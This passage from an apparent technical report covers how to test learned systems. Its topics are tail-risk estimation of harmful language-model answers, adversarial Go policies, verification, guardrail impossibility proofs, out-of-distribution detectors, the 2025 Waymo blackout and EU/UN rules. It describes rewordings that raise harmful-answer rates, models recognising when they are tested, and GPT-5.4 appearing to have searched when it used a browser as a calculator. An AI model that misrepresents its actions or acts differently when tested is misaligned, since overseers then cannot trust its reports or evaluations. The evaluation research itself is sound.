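Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models and showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled its words randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

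To avoid so many repetitions, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 answers sampled from the original model, and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some estimates are far too small to check against 10,000 answers, such as the estimated 5 in a trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully.

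An estimate for one request is also a poor predictor of the risk from similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a small test to forecast how likely the riskiest request in a much larger deployment is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The method estimates this probability for each test request, then extrapolates from the ten highest. It assumes that when the highest probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests typically has a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest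 of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 test requests to forecast misuse risk among 90,000 requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Both sets of requests came from the same source, and they state that the method assumes this. It also assumes that the highest risks continue a smooth trend. If a model had a separate weakness that only one request in a million triggered, testing 900 requests would almost certainly produce no evidence of it.

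#### When the triggering input is rare

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used models small enough to let them check their estimates by brute force. They ran models of one, two and four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tried to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, but it reports a probability of zero if it finds no input that triggers the output.

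Another of their methods doesn't need to find such an input. It splits the network's internal numbers from each run into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, assuming the two parts vary independently. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption tends to make the estimates too high for rare events, which is less dangerous in a safety test than reporting zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate, but it relies on a fitted statistical description of the network's internal numbers, which may be wrong in the rare cases that matter.

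A tester can also approach a rare failure in stages. Suppose 1 in 10 random prompts produces an answer of more than 1,000 words, 1 in 10 of those produces more than 2,000, and so on for six stages. The final event has a probability of 1 in a million, but the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than 1 in 10. After each stage, a program makes small changes to the prompts that passed to create a new set for the next stage.

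*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced excessively long answers. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internal workings. The prompts came from a formula that turns random numbers into strings of words, so the researchers caution that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the answer instead of the prompt, by putting more effort into partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

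#### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI avoids artificial prompts by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

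The forecasts were better than those from prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from replayed conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those from the difficult prompts. Hard cases help find failures, but without weights they give little information about how common those failures are. Models can also recognise many such tests. In the same study, a detector based on GPT-5.2 correctly identified at least 98.9% of traditional tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

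The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. This was mainly because the replay did not fully reproduce the conditions in which the released model ran. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

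Replaying conversations is still a form of random testing. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, which would combine realistic inputs with importance sampling.

That would still leave out inputs that have no counterpart in the recorded conversations, such as requests to use a tool that earlier models did not have. Every search is limited to the conditions it includes, so a driving simulator without floods cannot show how a car handles one. Better search methods find rare failures sooner within those conditions, but only people can add new ones.

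### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is unusually well suited to search because a computer can simulate it perfectly. KataGo, a top Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well in general. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders.

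The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs that the opponents had never trained against, so the weakness was not limited to one network. Human experts also learned to use the strategy without a computer's help.

KataGo's ordinary results did not reveal this, because a strategy that very few opponents use hardly changes the overall win rate. Once the strategy is public, any opponent can use it in every game.

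Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness, trained it repeatedly against new opponents, and replaced its neural network with a different type. Some of the defended programs withstood known attacks, but none withstood opponents trained specifically against them. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original cyclic attack, named after the ring of stones it involves. The defences had taught the programs to handle particular examples without removing the general weakness.

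As of that study in June 2024, no defence had solved the problem. A vendor's test using the old attacks could also mislead a buyer, because some of the defended programs would have seemed safe until a new search against the finished program revealed that they were not. Even a new search that finds nothing would be weak evidence if the searcher had little time or skill.

### Proofs that cover every nearby input

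Formal verification can prove that a stated set of inputs contains no failures. A neural network is a fixed series of calculations, so a program can work out how much the output could change if the inputs varied within given limits.

Suppose a neuron calculates 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The program passes these limits to the next layer and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is higher than the highest possible score for "no pedestrian", no input within the original input limits can make the detector miss the pedestrian.

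This simple method often fails to prove things that are true, because it ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons both equal x, which can vary over a range of width 0.2. Their difference is always zero, but the method allows any value between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer until the limits are too wide to be useful.

Exact methods avoid this by working through the possible states of the network. A common type of neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of states, although a good algorithm can rule out most without checking each one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks of this size that were designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. These networks had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft.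 The researchers could therefore prove statements about whole ranges of situations. For example, they proved that, within stated distances and speeds, a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

A useful property is much harder to state for a camera, because nobody can write a formula for all pictures that contain a pedestrian. So researchers usually prove that a network's answer for a particular picture stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small limit. A small limit makes the calculation easier, because most neurons then stay in the same state. Later tools such as α,β-CROWN can verify some image networks with millions of parameters in this way, but large language models have many billions.

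#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with larger networks because it does not examine their internal calculations. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this answer cannot change for any picture within a distance of

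σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function used earlier to compare accuracies. The guarantee holds because nearby pictures produce almost the same noisy copies, so a small move cannot overturn a large majority. If σ is 0.5 and 84% of the copies get the winning answer, the guaranteed distance is about 0.5. At 99% it is 1.16. Nobody can measure p exactly, so the system estimates it from thousands of noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

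On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system gave the right answer with a guaranteed distance of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 numbers in a picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 is very small, equivalent to changing every number by a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale. If snow changed a tenth of the numbers by 0.3 each, the distance would be about 37, more than 70 times as large.

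A proof can cover larger changes if somebody can describe them exactly. For example, a tool might prove that a detector's answer stays the same when a picture becomes up to 20% brighter. But no formula describes every flooded road or every unfamiliar vehicle. The proof also guarantees only that the answer will not change. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the original picture, it will miss the same pedestrian in every picture the proof covers.

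### Can guardrails be perfect?

Companies usually surround a language model with guardrails, which are filters that block forbidden requests or answers. Two recent papers use mathematical logic to argue that no guardrail can be perfect.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, the paper's proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

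Vassilev's proof itself establishes the narrower result that a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it must miss some true statements about forbidden prompts. These statements have the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. If the checker could verify such a statement for some x, a short program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found that x, and then output it. That program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement.

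But a guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt, not compute the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, which is useless but lets no harmful prompt through. The theorem alone therefore cannot show that every filter lets some harmful prompt through. Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length. There are only finitely many of those, so a perfect filter exists in principle as an enormous table of correct decisions, though nobody could build it.

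NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sound even without the theorem it accompanies, and the repeated failure of KataGo's defences is better evidence for it than the proof is.

#### When an exact filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every output a policy forbids and passes every output the policy permits. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

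A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would delete a user's files does not. A program could run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever end. For a policy like this, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

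Real models stop at some maximum length, so the theorem does not rule out an exact guard for any of them. Even without a maximum length, infinitely many mistakes can have a very small total probability. If the first mistake has a probability of one in a billion and each later mistake is half as likely as the one before, the total is two in a billion.

Amer and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the theorem sets no minimum error rate. A finite list can cover all but a millionth of the outputs a model produces in use. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on that list never lets a forbidden output through, and it wrongly blocks at most one output in a million. Such a guard exists for every policy, although no general method can construct it for every policy and list. Testing is needed to find out whether a real guardrail comes close.

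A guardrail with a low average error rate may still be inadequate against attackers. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, half of the attackers get a forbidden answer, and each success causes $1 million of harm. The expected harm is then at least $50 per user, even if the guardrail never makes a mistake with anyone else.

Amer and colleagues also show that some policies are easier to enforce on actions than on text. No algorithm can always tell from a program's text whether the program will delete a file, but a monitor that sees each command before it runs can block every deletion. This works only if people can list the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can see and stop all of them. For policies about the meaning or effect of text, Amer and colleagues recommend that the rules state a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to, and the kind of attacker the guardrail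 must withstand.

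## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar input and respond safely?

A system doesn't have to handle every input well if it can detect the ones it can't handle and do something safe instead. A pedestrian detector trained without images of snow would only need to raise an alarm when snow appears, and the car could then slow down. But most practical methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs lack the guarantees described earlier for systems that may abstain.

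### How detectors work

A typical detector scores how familiar an input seems and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a network produces one number per class, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its number) / (sum of e^(number) over all classes)

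If the numbers for car, pedestrian and sign are 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "car" is 94%. If they are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, it is 39%, and an alarm set to trigger below 60% would go off. But softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers, so −6, −9 and −10 also give "car" 94%, although all three are very low. Some detectors therefore use the numbers themselves instead of the probabilities.

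Other detectors use the features that the network computes from each picture before choosing a class. They store the average features of each class in the training data, then measure how far a new picture's features are from the nearest average. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. For example, suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A difference of 2 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds 16.

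The choice of layer matters because the last layers may discard details that would reveal an unfamiliar picture. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combines features from early and late layers in a detector called PRISM. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) compares each input with its nearest labelled examples in every layer, and abstains unless statistical tests clearly favour one class.

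An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different starting parameters or on different parts of the data. Disagreement among them can reveal an unfamiliar input, as it would have with the 100 copies of BERT. However, networks trained on the same data can share a weakness, and then they will not disagree.

SafeML, described in *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022), compares a batch of inputs with the training data. During development, it stores the distribution of each feature in the training data. In use, it collects a batch and measures how far the batch's distribution is from the stored one. For example, one common measure gives a distance of 0.5 if 10% of training pictures and 60% of the batch are darker than a certain level, and no other level gives a bigger gap. The system carries on if the distance is small, collects more data if it is slightly too large,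 and takes another action, such as calling a human operator, if it is much too large.

Larger batches can reveal smaller shifts but take longer to collect. At ten pictures a second, a batch of 1,000 takes 100 seconds. If a flooded street is in view for three of those seconds, it can change the distance by at most 0.03, so SafeML would probably miss it. The method is better suited to lasting changes, such as a dirty lens.

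### Why most alarms can be false

A false alarm occurs when a detector flags a familiar input, and a miss occurs when it lets an unfamiliar one through. Moving the threshold to lower one error rate generally raises the other.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 pictures is unfamiliar, and a detector misses 20% of those and flags 5% of familiar ones. A million pictures would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
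|---|---|---|
| 100 unfamiliar pictures | 80 | 20 |
| 999,900 familiar pictures | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Of the 50,075 alarms, 80 are genuine, or about 1 in 626. At ten pictures a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.008%, and the detector would then miss many more unfamiliar pictures.

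The detector's 80% detection rate also limits how much it can reduce the danger. If the system fails on every unfamiliar picture, perfect responses to the alarms would reduce those failures from 100 per million pictures to 20. This is a fivefold reduction, but a safety target may require a thousandfold reduction or more.

### Results on benchmarks

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, divides unfamiliar inputs into near ones, which resemble the training data in content or style, and far ones, which differ in both. Krumpl and colleagues added a category of extreme inputs from unrelated fields and compared 23 detectors. The table shows some of their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Each figure is the percentage of unfamiliar pictures a detector misses when it flags 5% of familiar ones.

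| Unfamiliar pictures | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other objects and animals (near) | 61 | 70 | 51 | 54 |
| Scenes and places (far) | 56 | 68 | 43 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 47 | 64 | 35 | 13 |
| Tissue under a microscope (extreme) | 62 | 66 | 55 | 9 |
| Industrial inspection pictures (extreme) | 61 | 29 | 59 | 0 |

PRISM detected most of the obviously foreign pictures but missed about half of those closer to the training data. The confidence detector did no better on tissue samples than on unfamiliar animals, so it can miss an input that looks obviously foreign to a person.

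Detectors built on larger networks also miss many near inputs. On an especially hard set of pictures similar to ImageNet's classes, PRISM missed 83%, and a detector based on a modified Mahalanobis distance missed 71%. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, the model trained on pictures and captions, and compares each picture with text describing things outside the known classes. With ImageNet as the familiar data, this method missed 18% of texture pictures but 61% of the pictures in a near set. CLIP's training data probably included many of these objects, so the experiment tests whether it can detect that a picture is outside a given list of classes, which is easier than recognising something entirely new.

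A detector that works well in one field may fail in another. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on medical images and found that results from natural images did not carry over. Krumpl and colleagues measured how often a detector gives a random familiar picture a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The confidence detector achieved 88% with CIFAR-10 but only 40% with surgical video, so it usually rated the unfamiliar pictures as more familiar.

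A tester can bound a detector's false-alarm rate by randomly sampling familiar inputs, which are available. The miss rate is much harder to establish, because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, and nobody has a representative sample of those. Adding a detector therefore doesn't remove the problem of coverage. A vendor who reports a miss rate of 9% has shown this only for the kinds of unfamiliar input in the test.

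### When can detection be learned at all?

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the group's 2022 study of whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. Detection counts as learnable there if, as the training data grow, an algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its class of rules allows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

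Fang and colleagues prove that no method can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because the two distributions can overlap. If a picture could come from either, the best decision depends on how often the unfamiliar distribution produces it, and the training data contain no information about that.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough in general. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks without overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are 10^7398 possible small colour images, so the result doesn't show that a practical amount of data would be enough. Detection is more feasible when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, which is consistent with the better benchmark results on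 far inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show how detection can work when every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region. If that region has a limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any stated false-alarm rate. But the number can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, for the same reason that covering numbers do. The developer also has to know τ, and a subtly different input may be closer than τ to a familiar one.

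### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, makes a system return a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability. For 95% coverage, it works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside 999 labelled examples that the system did not train on.
2. For each example, the developer calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the system gave to the correct answer.
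3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new input, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the limit.

If the limit is 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. Suppose the system gives "pedestrian" 55%, "cyclist" 30% and "sign" 15%. The set then contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the car can brake for either.

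The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 999 examples and the new input are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, though its sets will then tend to be larger.

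The 95% coverage is an average over all pictures. If 5% of pictures are taken at night, coverage could be 97% by day and 57% at night. If the system starts receiving unfamiliar pictures, exchangeability fails, and it may return a single wrong answer without indicating any uncertainty. Developers can also apply the ranking to familiarity scores, which limits the false-alarm rate to 5% but does not limit the miss rate.

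In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to a known change in the inputs by weighting each example by its density ratio. In the earlier snow example, the new snowy picture has a weight of 50,000, while the 999 pictures without snow have a total weight of about 989. The snowy picture therefore has 98% of the total weight, and the method returns every possible answer. This result is safe because it shows that the data do not support a narrower one. But the developer has to know the density ratio for snow, and the relation between pictures and correct answers must stay the same.

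Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that needs no density ratio. It adjusts the target error rate after each input:

new target = old target + γ × (0.05 − error)

The error is 1 if the last set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, each error lowers the target by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over 10,000 inputs, the share of errors stays within one percentage point of 5%, however the inputs change. But the system must be given the correct answer after each prediction, and it can only react to errors after they happen. The method works for forecasting daily electricity demand but is much less useful for preventing a car's first crash in snow.

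### Detection over many steps

An agent that acts over many steps gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step and false alarms are independent, 63% of 100-step tasks will have at least one false alarm. Keeping that share below 5% requires a rate of about 0.05% per step, which makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs.

An agent can also drift into unfamiliar situations so gradually that no single step triggers an alarm. A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, adds up small signs of trouble:

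new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + strangeness score − allowance)

Suppose the strangeness score normally averages 0, the allowance is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. If a car's drift raises the score to 1 and keeps it there, the total grows by 0.5 per step and the alarm sounds on the tenth step. The alarm is useful only if the car can still recover by then.

A sequence of observations can be unfamiliar even when each observation is familiar. A language-model agent that has tried the same failing command fifty times may see an ordinary error message each time, so the detector has to examine the history as well. Comparing a history with the whole training set can cause false alarms, because a minute of driving through a tunnel looks very different from the average training drive. It is better to compare that minute with other tunnel driving, if the training data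 contain enough of it.

### What is a safe response?

Detecting an unfamiliar input is useful only if the response is safer than carrying on. A program that reads X-rays can pass a doubtful image to a radiologist, provided enough radiologists are available and they can interpret the image. A language-model agent can ask its user before deleting files. Stopping is harmless before a task starts but may cause damage partway through, for example if the agent has moved only half of a company's customer records to a new database. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent check for problems before irreversible steps and save a state it can return to.

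When a car detects an unfamiliar input, it can slow down, pull over or stop where it is, but each response carries risks. In the earlier example, the detector raised 50,075 alarms to catch 80 unfamiliar pictures. If the car stopped at every alarm and 1 stop in 500 caused a crash, stopping would cause about 100 crashes, more than the 80 failures it could prevent. Testers therefore also need to measure how often the fallback fails under the conditions that trigger it.

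#### San Francisco's power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the reply.

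Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Fortune (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

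Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but that did not clear the cars already on the streets. City records show that reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing prepared with the city's emergency services. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

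Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

The cars generally recognised the dark signals, so the failure was mainly in the fallback, which was to ask remote workers for help. This works when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many cars ask at once. Suppose 800 cars each make one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute. Seven workers could handle the average load. If every car instead makes a request every six minutes, the average load requires about 133 workers. Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't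 calculate how large a surge it could handle. Remote help also needs a working connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars there ask for help less often. These changes address power cuts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several caused traffic jams in November because they could not get through flooded streets.

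Before the next storms, Waymo paused its entire San Francisco service from 4 a.m. on November 23, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Withdrawing the fleet in advance avoids relying on each car to recognise a flood and find somewhere safe to stop. This works for storms because forecasters can predict them, but an earthquake would happen while the cars were still on the road.

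## What do existing rules require vendors to test?

A rule can set a number (such as a maximum failure rate), prescribe a process (such as a documented search for hazards), or require an argument (a written case, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). As of December 2026, rules for learned systems mostly prescribe processes or require arguments. Few set a maximum failure rate, and vendors usually choose the operating conditions, tests and thresholds themselves.

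### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has its most detailed testing rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. The main robustness requirement, in *Article 15*, is that these systems have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness that stays consistent throughout their life, but the article sets no number. The provider, the Act's term for a vendor, must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in its environment. That wording is broad enough to include unfamiliar inputs, but it gives no method for testing them.

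Article 9 comes closer to a numerical rule. It requires providers to test a system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which the provider defines and which must suit the system's purpose.

A declared accuracy also depends on where the provider measured it. The WILDS tumour detector scored 93% at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70% at a new one. Article 10 requires test data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, which should stop a provider from declaring 93% for a product it sells everywhere. But the provider first judges which hospitals are representative.

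The EU planned to fill these gaps with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so there is no harmonised European method for measuring robustness yet. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) had already identified legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding article on general-purpose models.

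The missing standards are one reason the high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A model of system already on sale when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The law's explanation of this exemption does not specify whether retraining counts as a design change.

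Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The omnibus replaced a planned mandatory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the Commission has to publish by September 2, 2027. Monitoring can reveal inputs that nobody tested, but it will miss failures that nobody recognises, such as an overlooked tumour.

#### General-purpose models

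Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and enforcement began a year later. Article 55 covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and report serious incidents, but the article doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

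As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. It points instead to a voluntary code of practice from 2025. A company that signs the code sets its own risk thresholds. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The omnibus confirms that following the code does not create a presumption of compliance.

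### Automated driving

Cars have their own approval rules, so the AI Act mostly does not apply to them directly. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently.

UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on July 30, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a second group of countries that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of these countries is expected to start bringing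 the rules into its own law, but can decline if it gives reasons.

Both versions require a safety case, the structured argument described at the start of this section. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with a single performance threshold that every car would have to meet. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

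Regulation 185 is unusual in explicitly requiring coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". The ODD, or operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a manufacturer declares its system fit to drive, such as certain road types and weather. Assessors then check whether the simulated, test-track and road tests together cover the domain and its boundaries well enough.

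This is coverage by kind, and the amount of testing it implies depends heavily on which combinations of conditions must be covered. With ten conditions of four values each, covering every pair of values takes 28 tests, while covering every full combination takes about a million. The quoted paragraphs do not specify which is "reasonable", so an assessor has to decide. Road testing is one of the three sources of evidence that assessors consider. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, therefore seems to go too far in claiming that miles driven do not count as evidence under the regulation.

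Governments are still working out how to apply the text. In October 2026, the United Kingdom noted that some of the text's requirements lack matching instructions for assessors, according to document summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one learned model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistakes or find their cause, and the system has fewer separate parts for a safety case to explain.

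#### The EU's number for fatal crashes

The EU has had its own rules for approving driverless vehicles since 2022. A footnote in the text on EUR-Lex gives a rare numerical target, suggesting that 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing a system to market. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

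The zero-failure formula requires 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times Waymo's published total. The rules were written for small fleets, with at most 1,500 new vehicles of a type registered per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would take five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. A manufacturer therefore cannot demonstrate the target by driving before it sells any vehicles, and has to argue for it from other evidence.

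The EU rules also include precise requirements for particular manoeuvres. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

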